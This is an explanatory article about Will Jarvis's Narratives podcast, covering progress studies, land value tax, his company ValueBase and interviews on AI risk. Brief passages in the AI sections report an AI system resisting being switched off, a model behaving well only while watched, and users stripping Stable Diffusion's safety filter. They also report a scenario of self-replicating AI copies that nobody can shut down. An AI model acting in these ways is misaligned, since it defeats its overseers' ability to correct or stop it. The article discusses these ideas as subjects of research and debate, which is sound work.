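# Will Jarvis's Narratives podcast on progress, AI and existential risk

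## Who is Will Jarvis, and what is the Narratives podcast?

Will Jarvis is the host of Narratives, an interview podcast about progress, and the co-founder and chief executive of ValueBase, a company that builds computer models for valuing land and buildings. He started the podcast first, and from August 2020 to May 2023 he put out an episode nearly every week, talking with economists, investors, historians, philosophers and a few people who work on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). For a time he was researcher in residence at On Deck, a company that runs programmes for start-up founders. He started ValueBase with Lars Doucet, a game designer turned writer on land taxation, who had been a guest on the show and then often its co-host.

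### A father-and-son project

According to the Narratives website, the show explores how the world is better than in the past, how it is worse, and what paths lead toward "a better, more definite vision of the future". Jarvis covered decline in episodes on falling birth rates, Britain's troubles and men who have dropped out of work.

Jarvis read a version of the same sentence, stating the show's aim, at the start of many episodes. In the transcript of Jarvis (2021), *Progress, Petroleum, and the Future with Brad Harris*, the transcription software garbled the aim as "the ways that is worse in the past towards a better" future and left out his first name. Most of the written record of the show comes from such software, so one odd word in a transcript is weak evidence of what anybody said.

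Jarvis (2019) introduced Narratives as the work of "a father and son duo interested in narratives". The first conversation was about stories, and covered a trip to Oxford and the lessons of Christopher Armitage, a professor at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill who had studied under Tolkien and Lewis. The spoken introduction to episode 54, in August 2021, still included the name of Will's father, David Jarvis. Two weeks later, in episode 56, Will Jarvis introduced himself alone.

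Narratives began regular publication in August 2020, but its introduction may be older. The recording is dated 20 May 2019 on the website and 28 July 2020 in the podcast feed, where episode 2, on China, follows on 10 August. Jarvis may have posted the introduction a year before setting up the feed, or the earlier date may be a mistake.

Early episodes of Narratives feature a Christmas tree farmer, a 90-year-old violin maker, and a conversation between Jarvis and two siblings about what is wrong with modern science. In episode 10, from October 2020, Jarvis and his brother Glenn discussed GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model (an AI system trained to predict text, like the models behind ChatGPT). By the end of 2020, the usual format had become an hour-long interview with an outside guest.

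Doucet co-hosted many of Jarvis's conversations about land, and one with the British writer Ed West about national decline. Quinn Lewandowski appears in the titles of at least seven episodes, more than anyone else, on subjects from Bertrand Russell to the moral circle (the set of beings whose interests people think they ought to count). These episodes were closer to a running conversation than to interviews, and they are a better place than most to look for Jarvis's own opinions.

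Episodes continued to come out weekly until the middle of May 2023, when the gap between them grew to about two weeks. Episode 152, with Molly Mielke on cultivating agency, came out on 10 July 2023. The next episode, an interview with the writer and software engineer Patrick McKenzie, came out just over a year later, on 30 July 2024. It is numbered 153 and is the last in the episode list. The list has 152 items because the numbering skips 14 and 49 and one bonus episode is unnumbered.

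Jarvis also has a Substack newsletter, but it seems to be a second outlet for the podcast rather than a place for essays. The newsletter directory Reletter counts 148 issues, and the newest it lists are episodes from spring 2023. One post, Jarvis's *Misha Saul*, consists of a short episode description and a transcript. Readers interested in Jarvis's own views therefore have to look for them in what he says between his guests' answers.

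### What the show covers

Narratives covers a wide range of subjects, even for an interview podcast. Within a few months in 2021, it had episodes on the economics of piracy, the English Civil War, physics, the great books and the philosopher René Girard. But some subjects recur, and most of these belong to a few intellectual movements whose vocabulary the guests assume is familiar.

Economic growth, or the lack of it, is a recurring subject on Narratives. Economists measure technological and organisational progress by total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. The "great stagnation" is the slowdown in productivity growth in rich countries, above all the United States, since the early 1970s. In early 2021 Narratives had an episode on stagnation with Lewandowski and another with Jason Crawford, a leading figure in progress studies, a movement of writers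 and researchers who ask what causes scientific, technological and economic progress and how to speed it up. The economist Eli Dourado discussed stagnation on the podcast in March 2021 and again in February 2023.

Another group of guests came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with given resources. Many effective altruists accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists worry a good deal about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Many of them consider advanced AI one of the most serious such risks, because nobody has a reliable solution to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend.

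Jarvis first discussed these questions with Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, in September 2021. Buck Shlegeris came on the podcast in February 2022 to talk about AI safety, and Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist and writer on AI, was a guest in May. Emad Mostaque, then head of the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, appeared in September. Conversations with Dourado and Jeremy Hadfield followed in February and March 2023. Most of these interviews predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and the guests were discussing systems far weaker than today's.

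AI was never the show's main subject. At least eight episode titles mention AI, machine learning or language models. At least thirteen episodes cover land, housing or zoning, and those episodes were released closer together.

That run began one week after the interview with Grace, when Doucet appeared on Narratives to talk about Henry George, land and video games. According to the episode notes, from the spring of 2022 Doucet joined Jarvis for interviews with Nolan Gray on zoning; Joshua Vincent, who works on putting land value taxes into practice; and Daryl Fairweather, chief economist of the property company Redfin. Guests that summer also included Arpit Gupta on transit and zoning, Noah Smith on Georgism, and Sam Bowman on the theory that expensive housing underlies many other social problems. Stephen Hoskins explained how zoning affects the value of land, and Doucet returned as a guest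 to present the book *Land Is a Big Deal*.

In 2023 the subject grew more technical. Narratives hosted a historian of Henry George's movement in May, and in June Brent Jones discussed cadastres, the official registers of land ownership. The outline of the Jones episode runs to under twenty minutes and opens with an introduction to a different podcast, ValueBase's Assessment Matters. By then the company was clearly taking up Jarvis's time.

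### Henry George and the land value tax

Henry George was a nineteenth-century American economist, and Georgists follow his ideas about land. In *Does Georgism Work?*, Doucet (2026) summarises the theory as an explanation of why poverty persists, or even grows, where there is progress. When a town becomes richer and more productive, more people want to live and trade there, and landowners can charge more for a location whose advantages they did not create. A worker's pay rise goes to the landlord. So does much of what parents pay a nursery, because the nursery has to pay rent, as do the staff whose wages it covers.

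George's remedy is the land value tax, which taxes the value of land but not the buildings on it. In its ideal form, the government collects the yearly rent that the bare plot would fetch. George wanted this to be the only tax, with none on labour or capital. Doucet concedes that economists still dispute the "single tax", but reports that the land value tax itself has support from left to right and that most objections to it are practical or political. Doucet is an advocate, but the economic argument for the tax is standard. A tax on buildings discourages people from building, while a tax on land cannot reduce the amount of land.

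The practical objections are serious. When a house sells, the price covers both the land and the building. To tax only the land, an official has to work out how much of that price is for the land, then do the same for thousands of neighbouring properties that have not sold for years.

### ValueBase

ValueBase works on that problem. Local assessors, who set the values used for property tax, already use mass appraisal, which means fitting a statistical model to the properties that have sold and applying it to the rest. ValueBase's models are "land-first". According to the company's entry on *Level 1 Sponsor*, a page of the International Association of Assessing Officers, they combine several machine-learning methods to value homes, commercial property and vacant land, and more than 30 jurisdictions in the United States and Canada use the company's tools. The entry is a sponsor's own advertising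 and includes no error rates. Clients don't need to agree with George, because the ordinary property tax that most American assessors administer also requires good valuations.

The company grew out of a research grant to improve automated valuation of land and buildings, as Jarvis and Parkinson recount in *Valuebase IRS Presentation*. Their slides give 2023 as the founding year, but a company press release gives August 2022, in the middle of the podcast's run of land episodes. The first large investment became public in 2023. The Deep End's *Raising from Sam Altman to Build Land Valuation Models with Will Jarvis* (2023), an episode of On Deck's own podcast, reports a $1.6 million round led by Hydrazine, Sam Altman's investment fund, with On Deck taking part. In June 2024 ValueBase (2024) announced a further $6.3 million. Narya Capital led that round, and Altman invested again, alongside Nat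 Friedman, the former head of the software platform GitHub, and Julian Weisser, who had been the guest on episode 135 of Narratives.

Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT. Readers weighing what Jarvis says about AI companies should know of this connection and check the date of the remark, since he interviewed Grace, Shlegeris and Karnofsky before his company existed.

### Why Altman wants to tax land

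Altman had argued for a land tax well before backing the company, in a 2021 essay called "Moore's Law for Everything", and defended the idea at a seminar held by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. The transcript, *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (GovAI, 2022), sets out the reasoning. Altman expects AI to make intellectual work very cheap. Wages for such work would then fall, and a government that relies on taxing wages would collect less. Wealth would build up mainly in companies and land, so Altman would tax both and use the tax to give every citizen a share of ownership in the economy.

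Land belongs on the list because AI cannot make more of it. Cheap robots might lower the cost of building a house, but land would be as scarce as before, and people with more money to spend would bid against each other for it.

William Gale, a tax economist at the Brookings Institution, liked the spirit of the plan but worried about how to run it. He pointed out that if the government taxes only some kinds of wealth, people will move their money into others, such as gold, art and yachts. Altman answered that a yacht does not compound in value, so it does not produce runaway fortunes. He said share prices make the tax on companies easy to calculate, but admitted that at least one country would probably invite firms to move there to escape it.

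By contrast, owners cannot move land abroad, but it has no share price, so somebody must estimate its value. Altman's proposal therefore depends on the kind of valuation that ValueBase sells. However, at the same seminar Altman called his own economic and policy predictions "probably bad" and asked the audience to take his technological ones more seriously.

### After Narratives

According to UCLA Housing Voice, a podcast on housing research, Doucet had changed jobs by September 2026 and was working full-time for the Center for Land Economics, an organisation he co-founded that promotes land value taxation. Five years earlier he had thought that advocates had to win over the public and the experts before turning to the dull work of implementation. He now thinks that work comes first and helps to bring the consensus about. In April 2026 Virginia and Kentucky passed laws that let municipalities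 tax land at a higher rate than buildings.

Jarvis still works in property assessment and still podcasts. His weekly programme, *Assessment Matters*, is for people who value property for a living. In an episode that ValueBase released on 29 April 2026, he interviewed a county assessor at a conference in Branson, Missouri, about personal property tax.

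## How does the show treat economic stagnation and effective altruism?

Before Jarvis turned to the subject of land, he spent much of early 2021 asking guests why progress had slowed. One of the first was Jason Crawford, who runs The Roots of Progress, a website on the history of technology and industry. They discussed what progress is and how to speed it up. The reading list in Jarvis's *Progress with Jason Crawford* includes Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now*, a long statistical case that life keeps getting better, and Ross Douthat's *The Decadent Society*, which argues that rich countries are stuck. Much of what Jarvis discussed over the next few months falls between those two views.

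### Progress and decline

Jarvis's *Whig History, Decadence, and Stagnation* (2021) is a transcript of his conversation with Quinn Lewandowski about "Whig history", the idea that history tends towards improvement. Lewandowski accepts a version of the idea based on statistics. Fewer babies starve than used to, and hardly anyone disputes that this is good. But Lewandowski rejects the belief, associated with Hegel, that a cosmic law makes everything improve. People who half-believe in such a law see no need to check whether any particular thing is getting better.

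The opposite view, decadence, is that societies are losing useful "social technology". Lewandowski's examples were manners and representative democracy, which lets a country change its rulers without a war. But Lewandowski was just as wary of a universal law of decline. Pessimists tend to dismiss the fall in infant mortality, and optimists tend to dismiss suicide and the loss of social trust.

Jarvis offered a compromise, but said he wasn't very confident in it. He thought that poverty is falling across the world, but that life in rich countries is either improving more slowly or improving only for people at the top. In an episode released that April, he told another guest that the numbers look good, but that he sees "bombed out buildings and bombed out people" when he drives out of the big cities.

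Some of the evidence for decadence was weak. Jarvis described an experiment in which researchers left wallets in cities around the world and counted how many were returned, with China among the worst performers. A single experiment like this can compare countries, but it can't show that trust has fallen in any of them. Lewandowski's favourite argument was that the population is many times that of Elizabethan England, so there ought to be four or five living writers as good as Shakespeare. Lewandowski can't find any, but no one can fairly compare living writers with Shakespeare, whose reputation has had four centuries to grow.

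### Why college and doctors cost more

Michael Gibson, the guest who heard about the bombed-out buildings, dropped out of a philosophy doctorate and co-founded 1517 Fund, a venture capital firm that backs founders without degrees. In Jarvis's *Governance, Modernity, and the West* (2021), Gibson dates the slowdown to about 1971 and says progress since then has been slow almost everywhere outside communications. He told Jarvis that his great-grandmother was born in the 1880s into a world without cars, radio or aeroplanes and lived to see people on the moon. He said an ordinary worker's pay would typically quadruple over a lifetime like hers. He described total factor productivity as a rough measure that rose steadily until about 1970 and has since risen by something like 20%.

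College was Gibson's main example of a service that costs more without getting better. He estimated that its price had risen four- or fivefold in real terms since the late 1970s. A poetry seminar may be as rich as it was in 1975, but nobody would call it four times as profound. Jarvis's own example came from early in the pandemic, when he had been playing the video game *Red Dead Redemption* and marvelling at it. He then opened a $500 bill for a half-hour online appointment with a physician's assistant, even though he had fairly good insurance.

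Gibson blamed government, pointing out that health care and education, where prices have soared, are heavily regulated and subsidised, while the goods that have become cheaper and better are mostly ones that officials leave alone. He acknowledged that this was debatable, and Lewandowski had explained a rival theory, known as cost disease. The economist William Baumol argued that violinists' wages rise even when only factories have become more productive, because orchestras have to pay enough to keep them from leaving for factory jobs. A concert still takes as many hours of playing as before, so it becomes more expensive relative to factory goods. Cost disease also affects teaching and medicine.

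Both theories predict cheap televisions and expensive colleges, so the price comparison Gibson relied on can't show which is right. Baumol's theory explains housing less well, and Jarvis suspected that zoning rules and neighbours who block new building were driving up prices there. For education, Lewandowski borrowed the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that a subsidy helps only if it causes somebody to produce more of what is subsidised. In the early twentieth century, public money led to new universities, but more recently it has mostly led to higher fees.

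Jarvis said the cause almost didn't matter, because the urgent thing was to fix the problem. But the remedy depends on the cause. Deregulating colleges could lower fees a good deal if Gibson is right, but would do much less if Baumol is.

### Environmental review

Eli Dourado, who had worked on supersonic flight at the aircraft company Boom, came on the podcast to talk about stagnation and regulation. The show notes list the Concorde and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their actions. Dourado has also discussed NEPA on another podcast, and according to the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Eli Dourado on Supersonic Jet Flight, Energy & Climate Innovation*, he regards it as the major regulatory mistake because it slowed the adoption of nuclear power and made it harder for the United States to build infrastructure.

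NEPA took effect on 1 January 1970. It covers federal agencies' decisions, including whether to grant a permit to a private company or help pay for a road. At the time of Dourado's appearance on the show, an agency first checked whether a project belonged to a class of actions it had already exempted as harmless. If not, the agency usually wrote an environmental assessment, a fairly short study of whether the effects were likely to be significant. A finding of no significant impact ended the review.

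If the agency expected significant effects, it had to write a full environmental impact statement. Officials decided what the study would cover and compared the project with alternatives, including not building it. They published a draft for comment, answered the comments in a final version, and recorded a decision. Opponents could still go to court. In 2023 Congress set deadlines of one year for an assessment and two years for a full statement.

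The law lets an agency approve a harmful project as long as it has studied the harm properly, so opponents who sue argue that the study left something out. If they win, the agency has to do more work, so officials protect themselves by writing longer studies. Meanwhile, the developer pays to hold land and staff without knowing when building can start. The burden is greatest for new technologies, because agencies are less likely to have an exemption for something nobody has built before.

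The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) is a plausible explanation for why Americans build slowly, but a poor one for the whole stagnation. Asked what happened around 1970, the economics writer Alan Cole replied that NEPA would be too simple an answer. His *A conversation with Jim Pethokoukis on anti-growth politics* describes the law as one part of a larger movement that also included activism, intellectual work and court rulings. An American law also can't explain by itself why productivity growth slowed in other rich countries, and it wouldn't explain stagnation in fields such as poetry, which don't require environmental impact statements.

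### Ageing institutions

Jarvis tried out his own theory about 1971 on Gibson. In his account, the cleverest people went to Washington during the New Deal in the 1930s and founded new agencies. By 1971 most of them had gone, and the agencies had been getting steadily worse. Gibson agreed, but extended the theory to all institutions. In his view, a young organisation has energy and room to experiment, but over time its rules harden and people rise by pleasing their superiors. A company in that condition goes out of business, while a government agency can carry on as what Gibson calls a zombie. His example was NASA, which attracted many of the best minds during the space race but had become sclerotic by the mid-1970s.

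Gibson was impressed that a researcher at Moderna had designed a Covid vaccine within three days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence by email, but frustrated that the public then waited most of a year for it. He would have preferred human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately expose vaccinated volunteers to the virus. He compared a conventional trial to handing somebody a parachute and waiting to see whether they happen to fall out of an aeroplane. Challenge trials do show sooner whether a vaccine blocks infection. But they use few people, usually young and healthy, so they provide little evidence about the elderly or about a side effect that affects one person in several thousand.

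Jarvis and Lewandowski had already discussed why a regulator would choose to move slowly. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves American medicines, gets no credit for the people it saves by acting quickly and plenty of blame for those a vaccine harms. Lewandowski thought that institutions in general go wrong when they can't specify what they want. They pursue a measurable substitute instead, and the people who are good at office politics take over. Jarvis brought up Don Braben, a previous guest, who thinks funders should find scientists capable of breakthroughs, give them money and leave them alone.

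Jarvis suggested repairing a bureaucracy by moving it. His example was North Carolina's Division of Motor Vehicles, whose headquarters a state senator had got moved from Raleigh to Jarvis's home town, Rocky Mount, which Jarvis said was about 90 miles away. Most of the staff quit, and in his telling this let the agency start again. People can now renew a driving licence on an app. Gibson compared this with *The Rise and Decline of Nations*, in which the economist Mancur Olson argued that Germany and Japan grew so quickly after 1945 because the war had removed the interest groups that used to block newcomers.

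Both cases have simpler explanations. A state can introduce an app without moving its office, and countries that rebuild ruined factories with modern machinery tend to grow fast anyway. Gibson prefers to start again peacefully, with charter cities, which are new towns with their own laws. People would move there by choice, and existing governments would have to improve to keep their residents.

Jarvis asked whether many small competing states, though perhaps more inventive, would also fight more than states under one dominant power. Gibson said he would accept small skirmishes to avoid a global catastrophe or a single totalitarian state. He knew the case for world government in Robert Wright's *Nonzero*, which argues that pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate change need worldwide cooperation. But he objected that a world government would age like any other institution, and nobody could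 leave it. He called it "almost an existential threat", comparable to asteroids and volcanic eruptions. People who worry about existential risk often want more global coordination, which Gibson sees as one of the dangers.

### Choosing a cause and a career

Gibson and Jarvis also thought talented graduates were going into the wrong careers. Jarvis had complained about this in a short essay for his university, which took out the name of the consulting firm McKinsey for fear of upsetting recruiters. Gibson said young people take jobs in finance and consulting to keep their options open, but by their thirties they have a mortgage and can't afford to take risks.

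Early effective altruists saw well-paid jobs as a way to do good by donating much of the salary, which they called earning to give. Ben Kuhn tried it, and explained in Jarvis's *Be Intentional with Ben Kuhn* (2021) why he stopped. He had built machine-learning models for a hedge fund that bought personal loans. The models were already good, and the fund needed investors more than better models. Kuhn tried selling a little but wasn't good at it. He also didn't much care whether the fund succeeded, and he found it hard to concentrate.

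He then joined Wave, a company that lets people in African countries send money by phone, and became its chief technology officer. Although the programming was simpler and he spent some months doing the accounts, he worked much better because he cared about the result. When Jarvis asked whether this was more rewarding than earning to give, Kuhn said it definitely was and he had underrated the difference. He advised listeners to look for work that "resonates" and not to settle for less, though he added that some might need to hear the opposite. He also warned that people very easily convince themselves that their work is important. He had chosen to earn to give partly because most software companies' talk of improving the world sounded bogus to him.

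To support his claims for Wave, Kuhn said that its largest competitor in Senegal had been collecting about 1% of national income in transfer fees before Wave arrived with lower prices. He also cited economists who estimated that M-Pesa, an older service in Kenya, had lifted 2% of households there out of extreme poverty. They compared towns that got their first M-Pesa agent early with towns that got one late, which is a sensible method provided the company didn't send its first agents to the towns that were already growing fastest. Kuhn was most excited about the longer term. He expected electronic payments to make new kinds of companies possible, because an online shop, for example, can't do much business where customers must pay the courier in cash.

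Jarvis had been less friendly to effective altruism in the conversation on the porch. He described a thought experiment that someone had put to William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the movement's founders. One house contains a million dollars, which would save a thousand lives. The house beside it is on fire with two children inside, and there is time to enter only one house. Jarvis had enjoyed MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better* but thought MacAskill took too hard a line on this question, which made him a poor salesman for the movement.

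Lewandowski would almost certainly save the children, partly because people are right to doubt whether the money would do what it promised. Jarvis agreed, and said that the vast majority of non-profits are essentially scams. But distrust alone doesn't justify this choice. With a thousand lives against two, the money is the better bet if it has more than a 1-in-500 chance of working as advertised. Effective altruists agree that many charities achieve little, which is why they put so much effort into comparing them. Lewandowski had made a better argument a few minutes earlier, when explaining why surgeons shouldn't kill one patient to save several others with the organs. Everyone is worse off in a society where people can't trust each other not to do such things, and the same may be true of a society where people don't rescue their neighbours' children from a fire.

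Aaron Bergman, a recent Georgetown University graduate and a member of its effective altruism group, also appeared on the show. According to the group's announcement, *Aaron Bergman on the Narratives Podcast*, he discussed a key mistake people make when choosing a career, how society treats children, and whether medicines should need FDA approval at all. FDA approval was already a familiar subject on the show.

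Jarvis's *David Goldberg*, released on 29 August 2022, is an interview about giving money away and how founders should set their priorities. Goldberg runs Founders Pledge, which asks entrepreneurs to commit part of their shares to charity. The organisation had raised $64 million in legally binding pledges in its first eight months, according to 80,000 Hours' *One of the most exciting new effective altruist organisations* (2015). That was the value of shares in young companies, many of which fail, so the money was far from certain. Goldberg learned more about effective altruism from the interviewer at 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists, and then built it into the mission of Founders Pledge. Jarvis had a practical reason to be interested, since he was becoming a founder at about that time.

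Jacy Reese Anthis, an animal rights activist who founded the Sentience Institute, raised the question of who should benefit. Jarvis's *Expanding The Moral Circle with Jacy Reese Anthis* (2021) is about widening moral concern, classically from relatives to people of other races and then to animals. According to a post written for Convergence Analysis, the image of a circle obscures differences in how much each being matters. A person may think that chickens and humans both matter, but not equally, so being inside the circle doesn't settle how much anybody should spend on chickens. Jarvis returned to the idea with Lewandowski and with a blogger called Philosophy Bear. According to Narratives, the conversation with Philosophy Bear also covered the prospect of bringing everyone back from the dead.

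Longtermism extends the same concern to people who don't exist yet. It didn't come up in the conversation on the porch or in the one with Kuhn, whose beneficiaries were living people with phones. Jarvis discussed existential risk with Katja Grace in the episode after Kuhn's, and he also had a guest from the Long Now Foundation to discuss the very distant future.

### Growth or existential risk?

Kuhn's case for Wave is largely a case for economic growth, so progress studies and effective altruism overlap. They differ over whether the next dollar or career would do more good by promoting growth, as Crawford's side argues, or by lowering existential risk, as longtermists argue. The two camps have mostly debated this outside the podcast.

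The argument for growth rests on compounding. American total factor productivity grew by about 2% a year after the Second World War, but by 2005 its growth had slowed to about 0.3% a year. Productivity doubles in 35 years at the first rate and in about 230 at the second. Restoring even part of the lost growth would help nearly everyone alive and their descendants.

Longtermists answer that extinction is permanent, while delayed growth still arrives eventually. If humanity could survive for another million years, lowering the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would add an average of a thousand years to its survival, while bringing progress forward by a decade would gain roughly one decade of better living. Investors and governments also spend heavily on growth already, so one more person should make a bigger difference by working on risks that hardly anyone else works on.

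People on the side of growth reply that nobody can tell whether a project has lowered the risk by a tenth of a point or by nothing, so the calculation multiplies an enormous number by a guess. They add that wealth and technology protect people, since a poorer and less inventive world could not have designed a vaccine in three days. Longtermists accept this but point out that advances in biology also help people make new diseases. They want defences to arrive before the dangers, and would slow some technologies to achieve this. Their opponents doubt that anyone can predict the right order, and they fear the authority that would have to enforce it, much as Gibson fears a world government.

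The arithmetic strongly favors the longtermists if they can reduce the risk even slightly. The other side's best argument is that they can't, or that their methods would cause serious harm. Dourado took up the second argument when he returned to the podcast in 2023 for *Eli Dourado - LLMs, Stagnation, and Alignment*, in which he and Jarvis discussed how work on alignment could make the great stagnation worse.

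## What do guests on the show say about the dangers of AI?

At least nine of the 152 episodes listed by Narratives have AI, alignment or existential risk in the title, including Dourado's second appearance. Five of the nine came out in 2022, including interviews with Jeffrey Ladish and Zohar Atkins. Only some of the guests came to warn people about AI. Katja Grace, Buck Shlegeris and Holden Karnofsky worked on the dangers, but Emad Mostaque ran a company that gave its models away, and Abhay Venkatesh, a guest in December 2021, wrote software for a defence contractor.

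### How much warning would people get?

Grace runs AI Impacts, a non-profit that collects evidence about the future of AI. Jarvis and Quinn Lewandowski interviewed her, and according to Narratives they discussed existential risks, the current state of the world and AI safety.

The usual argument that AI could cause human extinction is that very capable AI systems will pursue goals. Those goals will probably be bad for people, because nobody knows how to specify exactly what people want, and because almost any goal is easier to reach if the system has more resources and can't be switched off. But a system can be very capable without having long-term goals, and one whose goals are slightly wrong might still leave people well off. Grace later published a long list of weak points in the argument.

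In July 2021, two months before her Narratives episode came out, Grace explained her work on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research (transcribed in Filan's *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*). She breaks a question nobody can answer, such as whether AI will wipe people out, into smaller ones until she reaches something she can look up. One of these was whether anyone had made fairly good cotton gins, machines that separate cotton fibre from seed, just before Eli Whitney made his. If they had, Whitney's gin was one more improvement rather than a leap. AI Impacts has collected cases like this to find out how often, and in what circumstances, technologies leap ahead.

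This matters because if AI jumped straight from modest to superhuman ability, researchers would need to have solved alignment beforehand. With gradual progress, they could first study systems that were nearly as capable and learn from what went wrong.

Grace thought AI commonly takes decades to go from the level of a mediocre human to beating the best, though she hadn't checked every field systematically. Early chess programs played at roughly amateur level, and it took about 50 years to get from there to beating the best players. She said people often claim instead that AI slowly reaches the level of a mediocre human and then quickly surpasses everyone.

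Chess now looks like a poor guide to how quickly language models improve. In 2020 GPT-3 couldn't reliably multiply two-digit numbers, and in 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. That improvement wasn't overnight, but it took five years, far less than the 50 in chess.

### What AI researchers expected

Grace was also the lead author of a well-known survey of AI researchers. In 2016 she and her colleagues wrote to people who had presented papers at two large machine-learning conferences the year before, and about 20% replied. The team tried not to reveal that the survey was about safety and the long-term future until respondents had started it, so that people already interested in those topics wouldn't be more likely to answer.

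Respondents collectively gave a 50% chance that within 45 years, or by 2061, machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. But when Grace asked when every occupation would be automated, their combined answer was about 120 years. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close.

Smaller changes in the question also changed the answers. People's forecasts were about a decade sooner when Grace named a probability and asked for the year than when she named a year and asked for the probability. She guessed that people like to give low probabilities. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to outperform people in about 30 years, while those who studied in North America expected it to take 74. She had no good explanation for that gap.

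Grace accepted that these differences should lower confidence in the results quite a lot, but thought an average over many versions of the question might still be useful. Averaging helps only if the errors cancel out, so it can't correct a mistake that most researchers share, and people who are good at building AI aren't necessarily good at predicting it. The survey is better evidence that plenty of people in the field take the prospect of drastic change seriously, a more modest claim that Grace also had in mind.

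More researchers worried about alignment by the time Grace repeated her survey. In *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, she reported that the share who gave the problem the top rating for importance had risen from 5% to 20%, and the share who thought it much harder than other problems had risen from 9% to 26%. But only 8% gave the top rating to the value of working on it now, up from 1%. Asked about her own outlook, Grace said her main source of optimism was that people in AI safety, her own field, are probably mistaken about how bad things are.

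Grace has continued to survey researchers, and the Future of Life Institute's *Katja Grace on the Largest Survey of AI Researchers* (2024) covers a bigger study. She still thinks the danger is real, and in *Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes* (2026) she recommends a podcast in which the journalist Ben Bradford presents her case that AI poses an existential risk.

### Why the stakes could be so high

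Shlegeris was chief technology officer of Redwood Research when he came on the show in February 2022. His conversation with Jarvis, in *AI Safety with Buck Shlegeris*, also covered effective altruism, careers and how to seek out criticism. According to the podcast Clearer Thinking, Redwood is an independent alignment research organisation, and Shlegeris led its work on interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a trained neural network. Researchers want to look inside a model because one that behaved well only while people were watching would still pass their tests.

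Karnofsky's interview that May was about AI, philanthropy and the future. He had already argued on another programme, in *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, that this century may matter more than any other. AI could set off an explosion in economic growth and scientific discovery. This could lead to a civilisation that spreads across the galaxy and is stable enough to stay much the same for a very long time. If so, decisions made in the next few decades could determine what that civilisation is like.

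Karnofsky thought there was a "really good chance" that this is the most important century. When his interviewer suggested that much of the argument would still hold if the chance were only 0.1%, he said he wasn't sure it would. He didn't want to rest his case on longtermists' calculations about tiny probabilities.

This changes the dispute between growth and existential risk, because the same technology would bring both. But the explosion might not come, because even if AI did all the thinking, people would still have to build factories and wait for the results of medical trials. The slowest steps would limit overall growth, as the violinists do in Baumol's theory.

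According to Clearer Thinking, Karnofsky now works at the AI company Anthropic, where he helps design its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules on what safeguards it needs as its models become more capable. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he discusses whether anyone can trust such a company. He also argues that the race to build human-level AI is not a coordination failure, a situation in which all the companies would prefer to slow down but none would dare to go first.

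### Should companies give their models away?

Mostaque came on the show in September 2022, four weeks after his company, Stability AI, released Stable Diffusion. Doucet co-hosted the interview. According to *Emad Mostaque* (Jarvis, 2022), they discussed the release, AI ethics, alignment and the future of large language models. Stable Diffusion generates images, though the episode description calls it a language model. It starts with random noise and removes it in steps, guided by the user's written description, until a picture remains.

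OpenAI kept its image generator, DALL-E 2, on its servers, so it could refuse a request or ban a user. Stability AI published the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of its model, Stable Diffusion, so anyone with a good home computer could run it without asking permission.

Mostaque defended this partly as a matter of freedom. A month after the Narratives episode, he said on the technology podcast Hard Fork (2022) that the model was "one of the ultimate tools for freedom of expression", as long as a few censorious technology giants didn't control it. Dourado, who came on Narratives the next year, also had political reasons for wanting open models.

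Mostaque thought openness would make AI safer, too. O'Shaughnessy's *Emad Mostaque*, a podcast interview from October 2022, covers this and why closed AI is a bad business model. O'Shaughnessy was a friendly host, as Stability AI had just announced that he would chair its board. The following May, Mostaque told the BBC that "there shouldn't have to be a need for trust". *A.I. 'controls humanity' in the worst-case scenario* (Mollman, 2023) reports that he said a company working in the open should expect criticism when it does something wrong and, he hoped, praise when it does something right.

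There is much truth in this, since outside researchers can test an open model for bias or security flaws without the developer's permission, and can continue if the company closes. But publishing weights reveals less than publishing the code of ordinary software. Programmers can read code and say what it does, whereas a model's weights are a huge mass of numbers that even its developer can't read, so outsiders mostly have to find faults by experiment.

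Open release is risky because once people have copied a model's weights, the developer can't recall them or fix a fault in every copy. Users can also remove the safeguards. Stable Diffusion came with a filter for sexual images, but people could disable it by changing a line or two of code. Some used the model to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent.

The risk of releasing a model openly depends on what the model can do. Fake images can do terrible harm to their victims, but they are unlikely to threaten humanity. If a model could help someone design a dangerous virus, one malicious user among millions would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Supporters of open release answer that defenders get the model too. That is a reasonable reply in computer security, where defenders can use the model to find and fix holes in their own software. The reply is much weaker in biology,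 because nobody can vaccinate the world quickly.

Closed models have their own dangers. Thieves may steal the weights, and a few companies may end up with a great deal of power. Michael Gibson's objection to a world government, that nobody could leave it, would also apply to these companies if everyone depended on their models. Mostaque had a decent case for openly releasing an image generator in 2022. That case doesn't justify releasing every later model, because the harm from a mistake grows with the model's abilities.

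Mostaque told the BBC that, in the worst case, AI might spread until it "basically controls humanity", with perhaps a million copies replicating. Open release makes such copying easier and means nobody can shut down every copy. He thought it more likely that AI would find people boring and say goodbye, as in the film *Her*, though he admitted he could be wrong.

In March 2023 Mostaque signed an open letter calling for a pause in developing systems more advanced than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. According to Mollman, Stability AI was meanwhile releasing new products and trying to raise money at a valuation of $4 billion. The company had no language model as capable as GPT-4, so the pause would have held back its rivals more.

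Mostaque resigned from Stability AI in March 2024. He has since discussed a new project in The Cognitive Revolution's *Emad Mostaque on the Intelligent Internet and Universal Basic AI*. The interview also returns to the pause letter and the choice between open and closed AI.

### Drones and degrowth

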